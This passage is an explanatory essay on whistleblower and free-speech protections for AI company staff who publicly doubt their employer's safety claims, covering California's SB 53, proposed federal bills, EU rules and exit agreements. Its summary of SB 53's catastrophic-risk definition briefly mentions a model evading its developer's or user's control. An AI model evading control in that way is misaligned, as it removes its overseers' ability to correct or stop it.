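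The National Labor Relations Act protects employees who act together over pay or working conditions, whether or not they have a union. It would probably cover Ruth and three colleagues if they complained publicly that managers made them approve safety tests at the end of 14-hour days. Her forecast is different because she speaks only for herself, and about the company's product. In 1953, the Supreme Court upheld a Charlotte television station's dismissal of technicians who had handed out leaflets attacking its programmes. The technicians were in a pay dispute, but the leaflets didn't mention it. The Act also excludes supervisors, which could rule out many team leads.

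California law goes further. Employers there may not stop staff from disclosing information about working conditions, or try to control their political activities. The state's Supreme Court has read "political" broadly enough to include promoting a cause. Ruth might therefore be safer if she said both that the methods will probably fail and that the legislature should pass a testing bill. If the company dismissed her, it would argue that it did so because of the forecast, not the politics, and a court would have to decide whether that was true.

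The state's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, protects any employee who reports a suspected violation of law to a government agency or a superior. That covers Ruth's third statement if the rule was a legal requirement and she makes the statement to an agency instead of the panel.

### What SB 53 added

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It applies to "frontier developers", which train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, and has extra rules for those with annual revenue above $500 million. According to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, also from January 2026, the only publicly known frontier developers were OpenAI and xAI. Companies don't always publish how much computing power they use, so an employee at another company may not know whether the law applies to her employer.

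SB 53 helps most with the second statement. Under the text published by FindLaw, a frontier developer may not punish a "covered employee" for disclosing a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety that results from a catastrophic risk. It also may not use a contract to prevent the disclosure. The employee needs only reasonable cause to believe the danger exists. She may report it to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, someone with authority over her, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem.

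That list doesn't include journalists, the public, or outside evaluators such as METR, so a researcher who told METR about a catastrophic risk couldn't rely on this section. LawAI notes that the law doesn't explicitly protect public disclosure even when danger is imminent.

The definitions in Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* narrow the protection further. They cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, which almost certainly includes Ruth but probably not Omar, who makes training runs cheaper. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon,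 carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control.

Ruth's failed test fits the last of these best. But the test concerns models that don't exist yet, and the company could reply that nothing it is doing now poses a *specific* danger. Her case would be much stronger if the company were about to release a model that relied on the methods that had failed.

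An employee's claim that "we broke a rule" also carries more legal weight in California, because large frontier developers must now comply with the safety frameworks they publish. A breach that used to be mainly an embarrassment can now be illegal, and any employee, including Omar, can report it under section 1102.5.

Even the first statement gets some legal protection. SB 53 forbids a frontier developer to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its models, or about how it manages that risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. If Ruth's managers honestly expect the methods to scale and have decent evidence, the exception covers them and her disagreement is only an opinion. If they privately think the chance is 40 percent but keep the unqualified announcement on the website for investors, she may have a violation to report. LawAI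 points out that employees had never before been protected in this way for correcting their companies' safety statements, though they can make these corrections only to the authorities.

The burden of proof favours an employee who sues. Say Ruth writes to the Attorney General in March and the company dismisses her in April, citing missed deadlines. She has to show that her report more likely than not contributed to the decision. The company must then prove, by the stricter standard of "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have dismissed her anyway. The court can order the company to pay her legal fees.

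Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed who was eligible and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted. The enacted text leaves large gaps. It doesn't protect contractors, whom AI companies often hire to test models for dangers, or the firms that carry out outside evaluations. A danger that might kill 40 people falls below the law's threshold, as does one that might kill hundreds in separate incidents. The state can fine a company up to $10,000 for retaliating, which is 0.002 percent of the revenue at which the law counts a developer as "large". Still, "illusion" seems too strong, because the law gives safety staff a protected way to report some dangers that break no law, and California's general whistleblower statute doesn't.

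### What Congress has proposed

The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a bill Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in the U.S. Senate in May 2025, would set a lower threshold. It would protect reports of any federal violation connected with AI, and of any failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. The danger would not have to threaten a minimum number of deaths. The bill would also cover contractors and former staff, and no one could waive its protections by agreement. An employee who won her case would get her job back with double back pay.

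Federal employees already have a version of this standard. In 2003 Teresa Chambers, chief of the US Park Police, told the *Washington Post* that staff shortages were making Washington's parks and parkways less safe, and the government dismissed her. A federal appeals court eventually ruled in her favour, and she got her job back in 2011. Courts in such cases consider how likely the harm is, how soon it might happen and how serious it would be. The harm suggested by Ruth's failed test would be very serious, but it is less clearly likely or imminent.

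However, Chambers had spoken to a newspaper, which the AI bill would not protect. It would cover only disclosures to regulators, law enforcement, members of Congress, and people inside the company who can act. The disclosure must also concern a failure to respond appropriately to a danger. If Ruth's managers delayed a release because of the failed test, they would have responded appropriately, and she might have nothing to report.

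The bill has not become law. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* describes a letter in which 22 groups urged the chairman of the Senate's health and labour committee to back the bill, because his committee has jurisdiction over it. wtfvote.us' *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* lists a House version, sponsored by Representative Jay Obernolte, as also in committee.

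In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Sayidali and colleagues thought this gave the proposal its best chance of a vote. But the Senate's motion to take up the bill was withdrawn on 23 July, according to BillTrack50. By mid-October the full House had passed its version, but *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) still compared it with the Senate committee's text. Filing an amendment doesn't put it into the final text, so AI staff can't yet rely on these protections.

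The Great American AI Act has gone backwards on this question. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released it as a discussion draft in June, and its contents list included a section against retaliation (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, 2026). The draft would also have overridden state laws on AI development for three years. A document from Trahan's office said that the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized" (quoted in Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026).

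On 23 July the sponsors introduced the FRONTIER Act, which grew out of the draft (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objects that the bill gives whistleblowers no avenue to report violations and overrides state safeguards with no end date (*FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*). One sponsor, Suhas Subramanyam, wanted a committee to take it up in September (Kelley, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*, 2026). LegiScan lists the bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee (*FRONTIER Act*).

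If the FRONTIER Act passed alone and displaced SB 53's whistleblower section, Ruth could lose her protection for reporting a catastrophic danger without gaining a federal one. Obernolte may intend his other bill to provide that protection, but either bill could pass without the other. All of these bills expire when the current Congress ends in early January, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them in the next one. A technology policy coalition has already asked the new Congress, in which Democrats take over the majority, to set AI safety standards (Dille, 2026, *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards*).

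### The European Union's rules

European law sets out most clearly when a worker may go public. The EU's 2019 whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. It protects contractors, former staff and job applicants as well as employees. A worker may go public if she has reported a breach to the authorities and they have not taken appropriate action within the time limit, normally three months. She may do so immediately if she reasonably believes that the breach creates an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, or that the authorities would be unlikely to deal with it.

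An employee's disclosure must still reveal a breach, though the directive counts acts that defeat the purpose of a rule as well as plainly unlawful ones. The AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks and to report serious incidents. Disclosing a hidden danger could therefore reveal a breach if the company had found the danger and done nothing. An employee who says only "I think our assumption is false" has not revealed one. The protection also depends on the national laws that put the directive into effect, so it is more useful to a colleague in the Dublin office than to Ruth.

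Britain, where Google DeepMind's researchers found lifetime clauses in their contracts, has its own statute. It protects disclosures about likely danger to anyone's health or safety, in some circumstances even disclosures to the press, and voids any contract term to the extent that it would prevent a protected disclosure. But the worker has to disclose information, and a forecast without supporting facts may not count.

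### Whether a company can enforce a non-disparagement clause

Protection from dismissal is little use to someone who has already left and signed an exit agreement, but several rules limit what such an agreement can do.

In *McLaren Macomb* (2023), a Michigan hospital had offered 11 furloughed workers severance agreements that barred them from disparaging the hospital or revealing the terms. The National Labor Relations Board held that merely offering such broad terms was unlawful, because workers would have to give up their right to discuss working conditions. A federal appeals court upheld the result in 2024 but took no position on the Board's decision to overrule its earlier, more permissive cases. In February 2025 the Board's acting general counsel withdrew guidance that had interpreted the ruling broadly. The Board often reverses itself after a change of president, so a departing employee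 would need to check that it still follows the ruling before relying on it. Even if it stands, the ruling gives supervisors little protection, and it rests on workers' right to discuss their working conditions, not on a right to criticise a product.

California requires most non-disparagement clauses in separation agreements to state that the employee may still discuss conduct she has reason to believe is unlawful. Unusually, this exception isn't limited to reports to officials. A former employee who said publicly that the company broke the law would have a fairly good defense against a claim that she breached her exit agreement, but the exception wouldn't cover a prediction that the company's safety assumptions will prove wrong.

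The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American investment markets, forbids anyone to impede a person from reporting possible securities violations to it, including by enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The rule also applies to privately held companies. In 2023 one such company, the energy firm Monolith Resources, paid $225,000 because its separation agreements required staff to give up whistleblower awards.

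In July 2024 the *Washington Post* reported that whistleblowers had complained to the SEC about OpenAI's agreements with staff. They alleged that the non-disparagement terms had no exception for reports to the SEC, that staff needed the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, and that staff had to waive whistleblower awards. OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected employees' rights to make protected disclosures. If the allegations were accurate, the agreements could be challenged on grounds unrelated to the threat to people's shares.

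Securities rules can occasionally apply to a stated assumption. A listed company that tells investors its methods will scale may be misleading them. In *Omnicare* (2015), a case about what companies tell investors when they offer shares, the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion isn't false merely because it turns out wrong. It can still mislead if the company leaves out important facts about the basis for the opinion, such as a failed test. Ruth could report such an omission to the SEC, but the law would treat raising it on the panel differently.

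### Which statements remain unprotected

The table assumes that the speaker is an employee with reasonable grounds. The federal column describes Grassley's bill, which isn't law.

| Statement and audience | California | Federal bill | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Our assumption is false", to officials | Only if the company's claim is unlawfully misleading | Only if it reveals a violation or a neglected danger | Only if it reveals a breach |
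| "Our assumption is false", to the public | No, unless it is political activity | No | No |
| "Our tests show a danger", to officials | Safety staff, above the catastrophic threshold | Yes, if the company hasn't responded appropriately | Yes, if it reveals a breach |
| "Our tests show a danger", to the public | Not explicitly | No | Only if it reveals a breach, and in limited circumstances |
| "We broke a rule", to officials | Yes, if the rule is a law | Yes, if the rule is a federal law | Yes, if EU law covers the rule |
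| "We broke a rule", to the public | Against some exit agreements, but not explicitly against dismissal | No | In limited circumstances |

Ruth's answer on the panel is in the second row. A lawyer would probably advise her to say nothing on the panel and, if she can find a violation, to write to the Attorney General instead. This gives a worried employee a reason to turn an honest disagreement into an accusation.

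### Whether the law should protect mere disagreement

Legislators had reasons not to extend these laws further. An investigator can check whether a company broke a rule, but not whether Ruth's 20 percent is right. Almost everyone at an AI company has an opinion about its safety plan, so almost anyone it dismissed could claim to have lost their job for one. If 300 of a company's 3,000 employees had posted doubts, and it dismissed 5 percent of its staff each year for poor work, about 15 people a year could bring such a claim. Under a burden of proof like SB 53's, the company might find it easier to keep poor performers than to dismiss them.

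A company also has a fair interest in who speaks and decides for it. If the head of alignment tells every audience that the alignment plan is hopeless, the company can reasonably give the post to someone else. And a bill that protected every opinion would face more opposition in Congress, where even narrower bills have stalled.

On the other side, employees can't easily tell what the current law protects. Before she speaks, Ruth has to judge whether her doubt amounts to a specific danger, whether more than 50 people might be hurt in one incident, and whether her managers' optimism is unreasonable enough to be unlawful. LawAI worries that uncertainty about the catastrophic threshold will deter people from reporting at all. A forecast is the least harmful of the three statements, since it gives away no secret and the company can answer it the same day. Reports to officials don't replace a public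 forecast, because SB 53 exempts covered employees' reports from California's public records law, so the public may never learn that a researcher raised a doubt.

Legislators could meet most of the objections with a narrow rule that bars a company from dismissing employees, or reclaiming pay they have earned, for giving a personal opinion about a safety claim it has published. Employees would have to use a disclaimer and reveal nothing confidential. The company could still stop sending them to panels or move them out of jobs that involve defending the claim, and a dismissed employee would have to prove in the ordinary way that the opinion was the reason. The rule should also protect employees who think the company exaggerates the danger.

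Connecticut already has a broader law, which protects private employees who exercise their free speech rights unless the speech substantially interferes with their work or their working relationship with the employer. Ruth's company might argue that her forecast had ruined that relationship, and a court that accepted the argument too easily would leave her with little protection. A rule limited to published safety claims would be harder to evade, because a company that asks the public to rely on a claim has little reason to object when its own researchers are asked about it. Such a rule seems worthwhile even if it leads to some weak lawsuits.
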